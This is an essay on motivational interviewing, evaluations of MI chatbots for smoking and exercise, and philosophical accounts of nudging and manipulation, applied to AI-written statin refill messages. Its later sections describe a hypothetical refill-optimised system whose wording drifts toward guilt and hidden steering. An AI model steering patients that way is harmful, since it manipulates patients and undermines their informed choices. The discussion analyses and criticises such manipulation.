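Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling method in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. It is the best-developed way of using empathy to change health behaviour, and its practitioners say it leaves the choice with the patient. The American psychologist William Miller described it in 1983 as a way of talking with problem drinkers. Clinicians now also use it for smoking, exercise and medication, and several teams have built chatbots that imitate it.

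Miller (2012) explains in *MI and Psychotherapy* that he meant MI not as a complete therapy but as a way to address ambivalence about change, in which a person wants to change and also wants to stay as they are. Many non-adherent patients aren't ambivalent. Some have thought it through and decided to stop, and others forget their tablets or can't pay for them, problems that MI can do little about. The patient in the statin example might be ambivalent if they are glad that the aching has gone but uneasy about their heart.

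### What the counsellor does

Suppose the patient comes back to the clinic and sees a nurse trained in MI. The nurse starts with an *open question*, which the patient can't answer with yes or no: "How have things been since you stopped the statin?" The patient replies, "My legs are much better. But my father had a heart attack at sixty, so I do think about it."

The nurse could respond with a *simple reflection*, which rephrases what the patient said: "Your legs have improved, and your father is on your mind." A *complex reflection* adds a guess about what the patient means or a link to something they said earlier: "You want to enjoy walking again, and you also want to be around for a long time." If the guess is wrong, the patient can correct it. The nurse might also offer an *affirmation*, which names something the patient has done well, such as "You noticed the problem and told us about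 it."

The patient then says, "Maybe I could try a lower dose." This is *change talk*, anything a person says in favour of changing. "I'm not going back to legs like that" would be *sustain talk*, which favours staying the same. Ambivalent people go back and forth between the two, and the nurse tries to bring out more change talk by asking about it ("What makes a lower dose worth a try?") and reflecting it. When the patient voices sustain talk, the nurse acknowledges it without arguing, then guides the conversation back to change. The nurse asks permission before giving advice and doesn't start on a plan until the patient seems ready.

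In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rose divide the method into two active parts. The relational part is empathy and a collaborative attitude, and the technical part is evoking and reinforcing change talk. A nurse who gave equal attention to everything the patient said would be doing the relational part without the technical one. Most of the ethical dispute about the method concerns the technical part.

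None of the four example messages is MI in this sense, because MI depends on responding to what the patient says next. Message B is the closest because it opens with an accurate reflection and ends by asking what the patient would like, though it gives information without asking first. Message C reflects a difficulty the patient never mentioned and goes straight to the plan.

### Human MI and medication adherence

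MI by human counsellors is better supported by evidence than empathic chatbots are, but its likely benefit is modest. In *Motivational Interviewing Improves Medication Adherence*, Palacio, Garay and colleagues reviewed 17 randomised trials up to early 2015, ten of them on HIV drugs. In the eleven trials that counted adherent patients, people who received MI were 1.17 times as likely to be adherent as people in the comparison groups (confidence interval 1.05 to 1.31). To count as adherent, patients had to take, or have available, at least 80% to 100% of their medicine, depending on the trial.

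The number of extra adherent patients this ratio implies depends on how many would have been adherent anyway. If 60 out of 100 patients take their medicine adequately without MI, multiplying by 1.17 gives about 70, so a counsellor would need to see about ten patients to gain one extra adherent patient. Across the confidence interval, that number ranges from about 5 to about 33. If only 40 out of 100 were adherent without MI, the same ratio would give 47, or one extra adherent patient for every 15 counselled.

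Motivational interviewing takes a lot of staff time. Most of the sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes, patients usually had several, and counsellors typically trained for about 24 hours beforehand. A chatbot that worked half as well would still appeal to a health service because it would save much of that time.

Several of the trials gave the comparison group about as much time with a health worker as the treatment group, on subjects such as nutrition or general information about HIV. Attention alone is therefore less likely to explain their results than those of the chatbot trials that compared a tool with usual care. But many of the trials were weak in other ways. Eight were too small for their purpose, and seven lost more than a fifth of the patients in at least one group.

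A later review, *Effectiveness of motivational interviewing interventions on medication adherence in adults* (2017), pooled 16 trials in adults with chronic diseases and found an effect size of 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20). Palacio and colleagues had found 0.70 in the trials that measured adherence on a continuous scale, but results varied widely across their trials and little across those in the 2017 review. The smaller figure is probably the safer guide for a patient on statins. If 0.12 is a standardised effect size, it would raise adherence from 60% to about 65%, or one extra adherent patient for every 22 counselled.

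The two reviews also have conflicting findings on how best to deliver MI. Palacio and colleagues linked telephone sessions to better results in one of their analyses, while the 2017 review found that face-to-face sessions worked better than phone calls. The findings on supervision are more consistent, since both reviews linked larger effects to feedback or coaching on counsellors' technique.

Other reviews are favourable but harder to apply to medicines. *Motivational interviewing in medical care settings* pooled 48 trials with 9,618 participants and found an odds ratio of 1.55 in favour of MI. If half of a comparison group reached their goal, about 61% would do so with MI. However, adherence is only one of the many outcomes combined in this figure. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacists Using Motivational Interviewing and Patient Outcomes* (Woodard, LaPresta and colleagues, 2026) reports positive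 results in 17 of 22 studies of adherence, but this count doesn't show how large the benefit was.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. *Advances in implementation strategies for treatment adherence in schizophrenia* describes a clear improvement within three months and an uncertain one at six to twelve months. This uncertainty matters for statins, which people take for years.

Some motivational interviewing was partly automated long before language models. In one of the trials that Palacio and colleagues reviewed, call-centre staff phoned people with multiple sclerosis every two to four weeks, and software guided the calls according to how ready each patient was to change.

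### The Toronto smoking chatbots

Engineers and clinicians in Toronto have spent several years building MIBot, a chatbot for smokers who are unsure about quitting. In *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections*, Brown, Kumar and colleagues tested four versions on 349 smokers in 2022. All four asked the same five basic questions: what the person liked most about smoking, what they liked least, what they would like to change, what that change would look like, and what steps it would take. The simplest version answered only "Thank you" each time. The other three used GPT-2, an early language model, to write a reflection of each answer.

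The main measure was how confident people were that they could quit, on a scale from 0 to 10, because confidence predicts quitting better than the other ratings the team collected. A week after the conversation, average confidence had risen by 1.0 with questions alone and by 1.2 to 1.3 with reflections, but the extra rise with reflections was not statistically significant. Attempts to quit did not increase significantly with any of the three versions that had before-and-after figures.

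GPT-2 also made mistakes that a counsellor would not. When one smoker said stopping all at once would be the best approach, the chatbot answered, "A smoker can't really do that." Brown and colleagues found poor reflections in 52 of the 349 conversations.

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and a long prompt instead of a script. The team refined the prompt with MI clinicians, who noticed, for example, that early versions talked too much and moved to planning too soon. The team tested the chatbot on 106 smokers, who typically chatted for about 19 minutes. A week later, their average confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5. About 60% of the smokers became more confident and roughly one in seven became less confident. Their rating of how important it was to quit rose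 by half a point, but their readiness to quit straight away did not change significantly.

The next table shows all five versions. The empathy score, out of 50, comes from a ten-question survey normally used to rate clinicians.

| Version | Confidence before | Confidence a week later | Perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.6 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
| First reflections (GPT-2) | 3.5 | 4.7 | 33.1 |
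| Improved reflections (GPT-2) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 35.3 |
| Longer conversation (GPT-2) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 36.2 |
| Fully generated (GPT-4o) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 42 |

Perceived empathy rises with each version, but confidence a week later is about the same for all of them. The newest chatbot shows the largest gain because its users started with the lowest confidence. There is no sign that the extra empathy made people more confident, which fits the vaccine trials, where the more empathic chatbot was no more persuasive than a web page. The newest chatbot may still work better than five questions and a "Thank you", since each version had different participants, and smokers who start at 2.8 may be harder to help than those who start at 3.6.

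Another reason to expect the scores to rise is that the researchers mostly selected smokers whose confidence was 5 or lower. Some of those people would have been having a bad day when they answered, and would have given a higher number a week later whatever happened in between. This is called regression to the mean. Only a control group can show how much of the gain it explains, and neither study had a group that went without a chatbot. The researchers also paid the participants, some of whom may have given the answers they thought the team wanted.

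Ali and colleagues compare the chatbot's empathy score of 42 out of 50 with an average of 46 for nurses in an earlier study. Only 11% of the smokers gave the chatbot full marks, compared with 48% for the nurses. It did poorly on showing interest in the smoker as a whole person and on helping to make a plan. Still, a four-point gap is small for a program that interacted with each smoker for about 20 minutes.

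The closest thing to a controlled test of the method is an experiment by He and co-workers, described by Brown and colleagues, that compared a chatbot that used MI with one that didn't. The 153 participants rated the two about equally for empathy, and motivation to quit rose with both. Those chatbots used prewritten reflections, so the result may not apply to a modern model. Ali and colleagues plan a randomised trial against a simpler digital tool.

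### How well language models do MI

Researchers test a counsellor's skill at MI by coding a transcript line by line. They count questions, reflections and remarks that break MI's rules, such as confronting the client, and work out how much of the client's talk about the behaviour was change talk. Ali and colleagues had GPT-4o do this coding, and its labels agreed well with those of four human coders on a sample of ten conversations. The team then compared MIBot with recorded demonstrations of good and bad counselling by humans.

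*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) describes a similar test in Singapore. Eighteen adults pretended to be physically inactive and chatted with three coaches in turn: Aimi, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.3; a member of the research group who had taken a short MI course; and a scripted program with clickable answers. One MI expert coded the transcripts.

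| Counsellor | Remarks that fit MI | Reflections per question | Change talk by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIBot (GPT-4o) | 98% | 1.3 | 59% |
| Good human demonstrations | 92% | 2.3 | 53% |
| Poor human demonstrations | 48% | 0.7 | 23% |
| Aimi (Llama 3.3) | 100% | 0.84 | 91% |
| Novice human coach | 100% | 0.62 | 73% |
| Scripted program | 100% | 0.25 | 67% |

The Toronto figures are averages and the Singapore figures are medians from a different coding manual, so comparisons only make sense within each study. MIBot's 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the scripted program in Singapore scored 100% without understanding what its users said. A high score on this measure mostly means that the counsellor avoided mistakes such as confronting people or giving unwanted advice, which is easy for a program that only asks polite questions. The number and depth of reflections are a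 better test. On those, MIBot fell between the good and the bad demonstrations, while Aimi did about as well as the novice.

The expert gave both Aimi and the novice an overall rating of 4 out of 7, or average competence. Some users found Aimi's technique irritating. One complained that it "repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me", and others got another question when they wanted a suggestion. Someone deciding whether to take a statin would have more reason to be annoyed, because they may need to know how much the drug lowers their own risk, and reflections don't provide that information.

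In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues trained three small Chinese models on 2,000 counselling dialogues that GPT-4 had rewritten in the style of MI. Two researchers then played the clients. The models' overall scores came close to those of real MI sessions, but the models used fewer complex reflections. They also wrote much more than their clients, averaging 44 to 52 words a turn against 11 to 15. In the real sessions, the two sides spoke about equally. Some of that difference may come from comparing typed chats with translated speech.

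Newer models would probably score higher, but none of the studies tested whether higher scores lead to healthier behaviour, and the clients in both 2026 studies were acting.

### Whether selective reflection steers people

Miller took up the ethics of his own method early on. Miller (1994), in *Motivational Interviewing*, calls it "a middle way between passivity and coercion". He observes that the question of motivation usually arises when a therapist sees a need for change and the other person doesn't. He then separates three things that critics might mean when they call MI manipulative: that it changes behaviour effectively, that it does so in people who never asked to change, and that it may work in ways they don't readily notice. (Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the next section compares their accounts.)

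Being effective doesn't make a message objectionable, since good advice is effective too. The objection that people never asked for the conversation is stronger for adherence messages, because the clinic or insurer usually makes the first contact. But the sender can largely address this by asking permission first. The 2022 versions of MIBot asked smokers whether they wanted to talk about smoking and ended the conversation if they said no.

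The complaint that people don't notice how MI works is harder to answer. Two nurses might respond differently to the patient who said that their legs were better and that they thought about their father's heart attack. One replies, "What happened to your father has stayed with you." The other replies, "It's a relief to be able to walk again." Both replies are kind and accurate, but after 20 minutes of similar choices, the patient will have talked mostly about heart attacks with the first nurse and mostly about walking with the second. Neither nurse has lied or even given advice, and the patient probably won't know why the conversation went the way it did.

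Defenders of MI can say that the patient supplied both reasons and can reject any reflection that is wrong. On this view, an ambivalent person is stuck, and the nurse helps them notice a part of themselves that habit or discomfort obscures. Miller describes the aim as drawing attention to the conflict between a problem behaviour and what the person more deeply values.

That defence depends on somebody knowing which value is deeper. This is fairly obvious for a heavy drinker who keeps missing their children's birthdays, but not for the statin patient, because wanting to walk without pain is no more superficial than wanting to avoid a heart attack in ten years. If the nurse decides in advance that avoiding the heart attack matters more and reflects the patient's statements accordingly, the nurse's priorities have replaced the patient's, even though everything said about the heart came from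 the patient.

The Singapore results also cast some doubt on the idea that change talk reveals what a person wants. Twelve of the 18 participants already met the guidelines for exercise and were only pretending to be inactive. A median of 91% of what they said to Aimi for or against exercising was still change talk, compared with 67% for the scripted program. They played the same part each time, so the coach's questions probably account for much of the difference. A real patient may also give reasons because someone keeps asking for them, and then take those reasons as evidence that they are convinced.

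One way to test whether MI relies on hidden steering is to tell patients about the steering first and see whether MI still works. The nurse could begin, "I'd like to see if there's a way for you to take a statin comfortably, so I'll ask more about that side. You're free to decide against it." MI doesn't require the nurse to hide this. If MI works as well after such an opening, the complaint is much weaker, but if the effect disappears, the critics were right about how it worked. None of the trials above tested this.

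Miller's article drew published criticism, including a comment titled *Motivational interviewing*. In its subtitle, Withers (1995) asks whether the method poses "a special ethical dilemma". Miller (1995) replies in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited* that it is hard to judge a method apart from the goals and settings in which people use it. This seems right, but it makes the case for MI weaker in adherence than in smoking. Smoking is very harmful, and many smokers want to stop. The statin patient has never had a heart attack, had a bad experience with the drug, and could sensibly decide either way.

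### Equipoise

Later writing on MI, including Miller's own, calls for *equipoise* in a case like that, meaning a deliberate decision not to favour an outcome. (In clinical trials, the same word means real uncertainty about which treatment is better.) A counsellor in equipoise may have an opinion but doesn't use their skill to promote it. The standard examples are decisions such as whether to donate a kidney, where it would seem wrong for a counsellor to draw out only the reasons in favour.

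A nurse in equipoise would ask the statin patient about life without the drug with as much interest as about the risk to the heart, and would reflect both answers back. MIBot's five questions show how equipoise differs from ordinary MI. The first two, about what the smoker likes most and least about smoking, are balanced, but the other three assume that the smoker will change something.

People use the name MI for both approaches. *Medication Non‐Adherence in First Episode Psychosis* describes MI as exploring the advantages and disadvantages of both taking and not taking antipsychotic drugs. *Advances in implementation strategies for treatment adherence in schizophrenia* says the counsellor should help the patient see the harms of non-adherence and the benefits of adherence. This second description leaves out the drugs' side effects, which are often why patients stop taking them. A clinic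 that says its chatbot "uses motivational interviewing" could mean either approach.

Equipoise has drawbacks when a patient is mistaken about the facts. Many patients in the Croatian heart-attack registry stopped their statin, or took it irregularly, because they thought their cholesterol was already low enough. A nurse who treated that belief as one consideration among others would be failing them. Their cholesterol is often low because of the drug, and the nurse should tell them so. Equipoise makes more sense when the patient has the facts right and the decision depends on what they care about.

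A person also finds it hard to stay neutral, because a nod or a longer pause can show which answer the nurse was hoping for. Software might have an advantage here, because a clinic could count how often its chatbot follows up on a patient's reasons for taking the drug and how often on their reasons against. The tool that Ali and colleagues built to label transcripts already does part of this. But anyone who wanted a neutral chatbot would have to change the targets, because the usual scores reward steering the patient toward change. In the manual that Hu and colleagues used, a counsellor earns marks for "cultivating change talk" and "softening sustain talk", so a balanced conversation would score badly on both.

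### Whether a system told to obtain adherence can do MI

A counsellor can want a particular outcome and still do MI. A nurse who helps smokers would like them to quit, and nobody thinks that this alone makes the method dishonest. But some chatbots persuade people without their permission, which is a departure from MI under Hu and colleagues' manual. The Pennsylvania vaccine chatbot was instructed to persuade parents "very effectively", so it wasn't doing MI, however well it acknowledged their concerns.

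The harder cases are systems that follow MI's rules but can't accept one of the possible answers. In the 2025 version of MIBot, a second copy of GPT-4o checks each reply before the smoker sees it. It lets neutral reflections through but flags any reply that "explicitly reinforces or validates the client's status quo", and the system then writes a new one. This safeguard is sensible because a chatbot for smokers should never tell anyone that it's fine to keep smoking.

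If a developer copied that safeguard into a chatbot for statins, the status quo would be the patient not taking the drug. Message B includes the words "it makes sense to want it to stop" and offers stopping as an option to discuss with the doctor. The checker would probably flag both and trigger rewrites until they were gone. The patient would get a warm message without its most respectful parts and would have no way of knowing they had been removed.

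Aimi raises a related problem. In MI, the counsellor and the client are supposed to decide together what to focus on. Aimi's operators set the target behaviour before the conversation starts, and if a user strays from it, the system acknowledges what they said and steers them back. This is reasonable for someone who has signed up for help with exercise, but a patient who gets a call about a refill hasn't agreed to any topic. If they want to talk about the cost of the drug, or whether they need it at all, a system built this way might steer them away from the real problem.

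Message D could go further, because a system that adjusts its wording to increase refills might well start using reflections, which keep people talking. The goal of increasing refills would not favor reflecting both sides evenly, and might favor dwelling on the father's heart attack. An expert coding the transcript could still find open questions, complex reflections and plenty of change talk, and rate it highly.

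You can't tell from a transcript alone whether a system is doing motivational interviewing (MI). It also matters what happens when a patient has talked over a medication and says, "I've decided not to take it." A counsellor doing MI may be disappointed, but would accept the decision, make sure the patient's doctor knows and offer to talk again. A system that measures success only by adherence would record a failure and schedule another message. A clinic could tell a chatbot that it hopes patients will restart their statins and still have the chatbot do MI, provided the clinic also counts an informed decision to stop as a good result and ends the reminders to that patient.

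## Nudging, persuasion and manipulation

Whether a warm refill message is manipulative depends on how it influences the patient. Medical ethicists often start from a scale in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp with Nancy King. The scale ranks influences by how much control one person gains over what another does. *Rational persuasion* gives no control, because the persuader only offers reasons, which the other person weighs and may reject. *Coercion* gives the most, because it credibly threatens to make someone worse off if they refuse. *Manipulation* falls in between.

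Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) quotes one of their in-between cases. A doctor has made it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but agrees for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly hard. Message C puts the statin patient in much the same position. It contains no threat, but a patient who has just read "I've been worried about you" has to disappoint someone to say no.

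Too much falls in the middle of the scale. Neither a voucher for collecting a prescription nor a doctor's reassuring manner is an argument or a threat. If all of this were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, argument would be the only acceptable way to influence anyone. Few philosophers accept that, so later writers divided up the middle. In 2008, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the *nudge*, a way of presenting options that makes people more likely to pick one without removing the others or making them much harder or more expensive to choose.

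*Salvaging the concept of nudge* (Saghai, 2013) builds on Faden and Beauchamp's work with a finer classification. The table lists its main categories, with invented examples.

| Influence | How it works | Example with a statin refill |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A threat to make the person worse off | "Refill this week or we will take you off our list" |
| Incentive | An added benefit | A voucher with each refill |
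| Behavioural prod | Triggers quick, shallow thinking and is hard to resist | A frightening message at midnight with ten minutes to reply |
| Nudge | Triggers quick, shallow thinking but is easy to resist | The pharmacy sends the refill unless the patient replies STOP |
| Rational persuasion | Reasons for the person to weigh | An explanation of how far the drug would lower this patient's risk |

Saghai has no separate category for manipulation. Many people would call a behavioural prod manipulative, and some would say the same of certain nudges. That disagreement recurs throughout the medical debate.

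### The medical debate about nudging

The basic case for nudging patients starts from the fact that wording affects their decisions. Patients are less likely to accept an operation if the doctor says it has a 10% chance of failure than if the doctor says it has a 90% chance of success. *Nudges and hard choices* uses this example to question how well people, left to themselves, choose what fits their values. If the wording will sway patients anyway, a doctor might as well choose wording that sways them towards health.

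In *Seeking better health care outcomes*, Blumenthal-Barby and Burroughs (2012) examined the ethical questions that each technique of behavioural economics raises. They don't give a clinic manager a rule for deciding whether message C is acceptable, and Blumenthal-Barby seems to think that no simple rule exists. In a 2021 book, she warns that there is no "single, simple account of the ethics of nudging" and offers a qualified defence, in which a nudge is justified partly by how much better off it makes patients. On that view, the weak evidence on empathic wording counts against message C.

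Cohen (2013), in *Nudging and Informed Consent*, was more enthusiastic about nudging. He conceded that it can improperly exploit cognitive weaknesses, but argued that in many other conditions it lets doctors help patients while respecting their autonomy. In one of his examples, a doctor tells a woman her cancer risk and how it compares with other women's. Cohen argued that the comparison adds relevant information and leaves her decision rational.

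Blumenthal-Barby (2013), in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, replied that the comparison works by causing fear and alarm, and that Cohen never explains whether a choice driven by alarm counts as rational. Cohen had also argued that a nudge that exploits flawed thinking can be permissible if it doesn't deceive. Blumenthal-Barby's counterexample is a doctor who yells at a patient until she picks the option the doctor wants, which is wrong even though the doctor deceives nobody. The counterexample seems decisive, and it applies directly to AI messages, because a clinic that has checked every sentence for accuracy could still send a message that is unethical for other reasons.

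Cohen's defenders also say that nudging is unavoidable. A doctor has to give either the failure rate or the success rate, and a doctor who gives both has to start with one of them. Brooks (2013), in *Should We Nudge Informed Consent?*, concludes that the only question is how best to nudge. A clinic could similarly argue that every message has some tone, so it may as well use the tone that produces refills. Noggle responds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man on his way to a job interview who uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out of the door. *The Meta‐Nudge* adds that many supposedly unavoidable nudges are in fact avoidable. Even if every message has a tone, a clinic can choose that tone for reasons other than the number of refills it produces.

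#### Whether the patient can easily resist

Saghai argues that a nudge can keep all the options open and still not leave someone free, because the person may be unable to resist being steered towards one of them. He therefore also requires the influence to be easily resistible, which means that the person can notice the pressure, can stop themselves from going along with it, and isn't in circumstances that make either much harder. Such circumstances include time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction and submission to perceived authority. His example of an influence that isn't easily resistible is a television advertisement for a drug in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people.

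In *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, Bovens objects to judging an influence by whether people can resist it. He thinks the difference between acceptable and objectionable influence lies in how the change comes about, and whether people are at least co-authors of it. A campaign against child abuse might work so well that parents who used to hit their children could no longer bring themselves to do it. They couldn't resist the result, yet the campaign doesn't seem disrespectful. But if a government inserted subliminal pictures into films to promote organ donation, viewers would be upset even if it listed the pictures on a website.

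In his reply, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, Saghai (2013) says he never meant resistibility to settle whether an influence is right or wrong. In his view, control over a choice matters more when the choice helps shape a person's life, and a public health authority needs no special justification for steering people in trivial matters. This retreat is reasonable, but it leaves open how the view applies to statins, because taking one tablet is trivial but living for years with aching legs, or with a higher risk of a heart attack, is not.

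Both ideas are useful for message C. In one sense it is very easy to resist, because the patient can ignore it. But it comes from a medical authority and may reach someone already anxious about having stopped. It also gives the patient little chance to be a co-author, since it offers no reason to think about and no option except the refill.

Ploug and Holm (2015) accept that nudges can be beneficial but want to keep them separate from informed consent, arguing that the two are valuable in different domains of interaction. This division fits two simple cases. A nudge could help a patient who agreed to take a statin but keeps forgetting it, while a patient who is still deciding whether to take one needs a proper discussion. Refill records alone don't show a clinic which case it has, so the division works only if the clinic first asks why the patient stopped, which is roughly what message B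 does.

Physicians interviewed for *Critical Care Physicians’ Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* found nudges helpful in acute situations with a clear clinical course, but were more concerned about autonomy in "gray areas" such as palliative care. The statin patient's decision is also a gray area. *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, a 2026 paper on how doctors word questions about resuscitation, calls it an open question whether nudging in general undermines patients' autonomy.

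### Four accounts of manipulation

People mean different things by "manipulation", which partly explains the stalemate. Four accounts of manipulation are especially relevant to messages from a clinic.

One account holds that a manipulator bypasses the other person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Noggle explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is difficult to decide how literally to take "bypassing". If the influence must work without any input from deliberation, hardly anything counts as manipulation. Even a guilt trip doesn't count, because the victim thinks about it and then gives in. If any non-rational influence is enough, then dressing smartly for a job interview is manipulation, since a suit worn once is almost no evidence of how a person usually looks.

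**Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions.** Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A person's attention falls short if they dwell on something that matters less to the decision. Noggle uses the manipulator's own standards, so someone who tries to make you feel guilty is manipulating you if they think you have nothing to feel guilty about, but not if they sincerely think you should feel guilty. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which a sincere but mistaken guilt trip could also be manipulation.

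Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that this account misses some clear cases. A husband who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his terrible cooking is pressuring her, not trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since widened his account to cover pressure. In a 2025 book, he argues that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that giving in to pressure against your better judgement is one such mistake.

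Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as influencing people in a way they aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition explains what is wrong with exploiting someone's biases and why manipulation tends to fail once exposed. But it leaves out open pressure that most people would call manipulative, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone or a friend sulking until you agree.

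**Indifference to reasons.** Klenk instead treats manipulation as a kind of negligence. A persuader picks a method because it helps the other person see what reasons they have, while a manipulator picks whatever works. On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative unless the method reveals reasons to the other person and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it hadn't.

On Klenk's account, a marketer can avoid manipulating people without caring about them. A poster about the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulative if the marketer wants to convince people by showing them those benefits. But Klenk does count it as manipulation when a politician wins votes with sound arguments for protecting the environment and doesn't care about the environment at all. Many readers will find this odd, since the voters end up believing true things for good reasons.

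### The example messages under the four accounts

The verdicts on the four example messages differ more than one might expect.

| Message | Bypassing reason | Faulty states (Noggle, 1996) | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain reminder | No | No | No | Depends on why the clinic chose it |
| B, warm and accurate | No | No | No | Depends on why the clinic chose it |
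| C, warm and incomplete | Only on the loose reading | Yes, if the sender knew about the muscle pain | Partly | Yes |
| D, tuned on refills | Depends on the wording | Hard to say, as nobody may have intended it | Yes | Yes |

Message A draws the least criticism, but it isn't especially respectful. It gives this patient nothing to think about and ignores what they told the nurse. Under Klenk's account, it could even be manipulation, if the clinic sends reminders only because they produce refills and doesn't care whether they help anyone see a reason. Most people would say that a curt reminder can be thoughtless without being manipulative, so Klenk's account seems too broad here. He could reply that, in his view, manipulation is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion.

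Message B is a clearer example of the same feature. One clinic might send B because its staff think the patient needs those facts. Another might send it because B produced the most refills in a trial, and would have sent C if C had won. Under Klenk's account, only the second clinic manipulates its patients, though both clinics' patients read the same accurate text. This is hard to accept if manipulation is something done to a patient, because every patient got the same help with the decision. The account makes more sense as a criticism of the second clinic, and it can be used to predict that the clinic will switch to C as soon as C produces more refills.

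The strict form of the bypassing account gives the wrong answer about message C. The patient reads the message, thinks about it and replies, so it doesn't entirely bypass their reasoning. Noggle's account explains the problem better. C draws attention to the chore of daily tablets and away from the aching muscles, which matter more to the decision, and it encourages an unwarranted sense of obligation. On his account, though, this is manipulation only if someone intended it. If a member of staff read the record, left out the pain and kept the worry, that person was manipulating the patient. If a model produced C because nobody gave it the nurse's note, the message may only be the result of carelessness.

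The influence in C is partly hidden. The message ends by offering a refill, so the patient can see that the clinic wants them to get one, and they can probably guess that the warmth is there to encourage them. But they can't easily find out that nobody has been worrying about them. Whether this deceives the patient is a separate question, discussed in the next section.

Message D is the hardest case for accounts of manipulation that require intention. No one at the clinic is trying to make patients feel guilty, and the software presumably has no view about which emotions are suitable. If the wording drifts towards guilt because guilty patients order refills, there is no manipulator on Noggle's original account. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle considers a similar algorithm and lists several possible responses, which include dropping the requirement of intention, saying that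 software manipulates only in a looser sense, and blaming designers who took too little care to stop the system from using manipulative methods. The last response seems the most useful for a clinic, because people chose the refill target and decided that nobody would read the messages, and they can be held responsible for both decisions whatever one thinks about the software's mind.

None of the four accounts classifies every message correctly, but a clinic can assess its messages without one that does. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethics can often do without a definition of manipulation and instead ask whether the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint is a problem. In message C, the features are a misplaced focus and an unearned sense of obligation, which Noggle's account describes well. In message D, the feature is a selection process that ignores reasons,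 which Klenk's account describes better. The idea of hidden influence is most useful as a practical check, because a clinic that wouldn't want patients to know how it chose its wording probably has something to fix.

### When an appeal to emotion is legitimate

The sympathy in message B can be as honest as the facts, because emotion can be part of good reasoning. Some fear of a heart attack is a fitting response to a real risk, and a person who felt nothing about that risk might make worse decisions. Noggle points out that ordinary moral argument often appeals to feeling, as when someone asks you to imagine being on the receiving end of what you're about to do. Klenk likewise says that people can respond to reasons through their feelings as well as through argument.

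Emotion also affects whether people can reason. Saghai lists anxiety among the things that make an influence harder to resist. A frightened patient may take in nothing after the words "heart attack." If a sympathetic sentence calms them enough to read the rest and ask a question, it has made them harder to manipulate. But the same sentence could also lead a patient who feels that the clinic has been kind to order the refill because it would be rude not to, without thinking about the drug.

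We can tell these apart by imagining that the statin is wrong for this patient. Perhaps the aching is an early sign of serious muscle damage, a rare side effect. We can then ask whether the feeling the message produces would make the patient more likely to discover this or more likely to take the tablets anyway.

Message B does well on this test. A patient who is relieved that the clinic takes the aching seriously will probably describe it to the doctor, who can then check for damage. The sense of obligation in message C favours the refill just as strongly whether the drug is right or wrong. It may even make the pain harder to mention, since complaining would seem ungrateful. Reassurance that goes too far also fails the test. Adding "please don't worry about the aching" to message B could have calmed a patient who had good reason to be alarmed. Message B's remark that the statin isn't always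 the cause is true but slightly risky for the same reason, though the offer to talk to a doctor makes it acceptable.

Graphic health warnings are a good counterexample. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet would frighten smokers just as much if smoking were harmless, and it wouldn't help them discover that smoking was harmless. By this test, the photograph is therefore manipulative. Yet Blumenthal-Barby has argued that graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even when they contain no new information, and most people would probably agree.

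The best way to fix the test is to limit it to decisions where the right answer differs from one patient to the next. Cigarettes aren't good for any smoker's health, so a fear that only encourages quitting won't lead anyone into a medical mistake. Statins for people without heart disease are different, because some of those people should stop taking them. The drawback of this limit is that it lets the sender decide which questions are settled. A vaccine campaigner might say that the vaccine is right for nearly everyone and use fear freely, which would be bad for the few children with a dangerous allergy to it. An emotional appeal on a nearly settled question should at least come with clear information about the exceptions.

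In a harder counterexample, the patient's daughter cries and begs them to go back on the statin. Her tears push the patient towards taking the tablets whatever the drug is doing to the patient's muscles, so she fails the test too. But few people would say that she is manipulating her parent, and the parent has reason to consider her distress.

Her plea, unlike message C, depends on the facts. If she learned that the drug was damaging her parent's muscles, she would beg them to stop taking it. So the test needs a further condition, that the speaker would reverse their plea if they found out that the drug was wrong for the patient. The clinic in message C already had the muscle pain on record, yet its expression of worry still led straight to a refill. With this addition the test seems to hold, though it now depends on something about the sender that patients often can't see.

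The test covers only the emotional part of a message. A clinic can keep a patient calm and still mislead them with selected facts. Message B is weak here because it says that the tablets lower the risk of a heart attack or stroke but not by how much. For a patient weighing that benefit against aching legs, its size is probably the most important fact.

### What changes when the influencer is an AI

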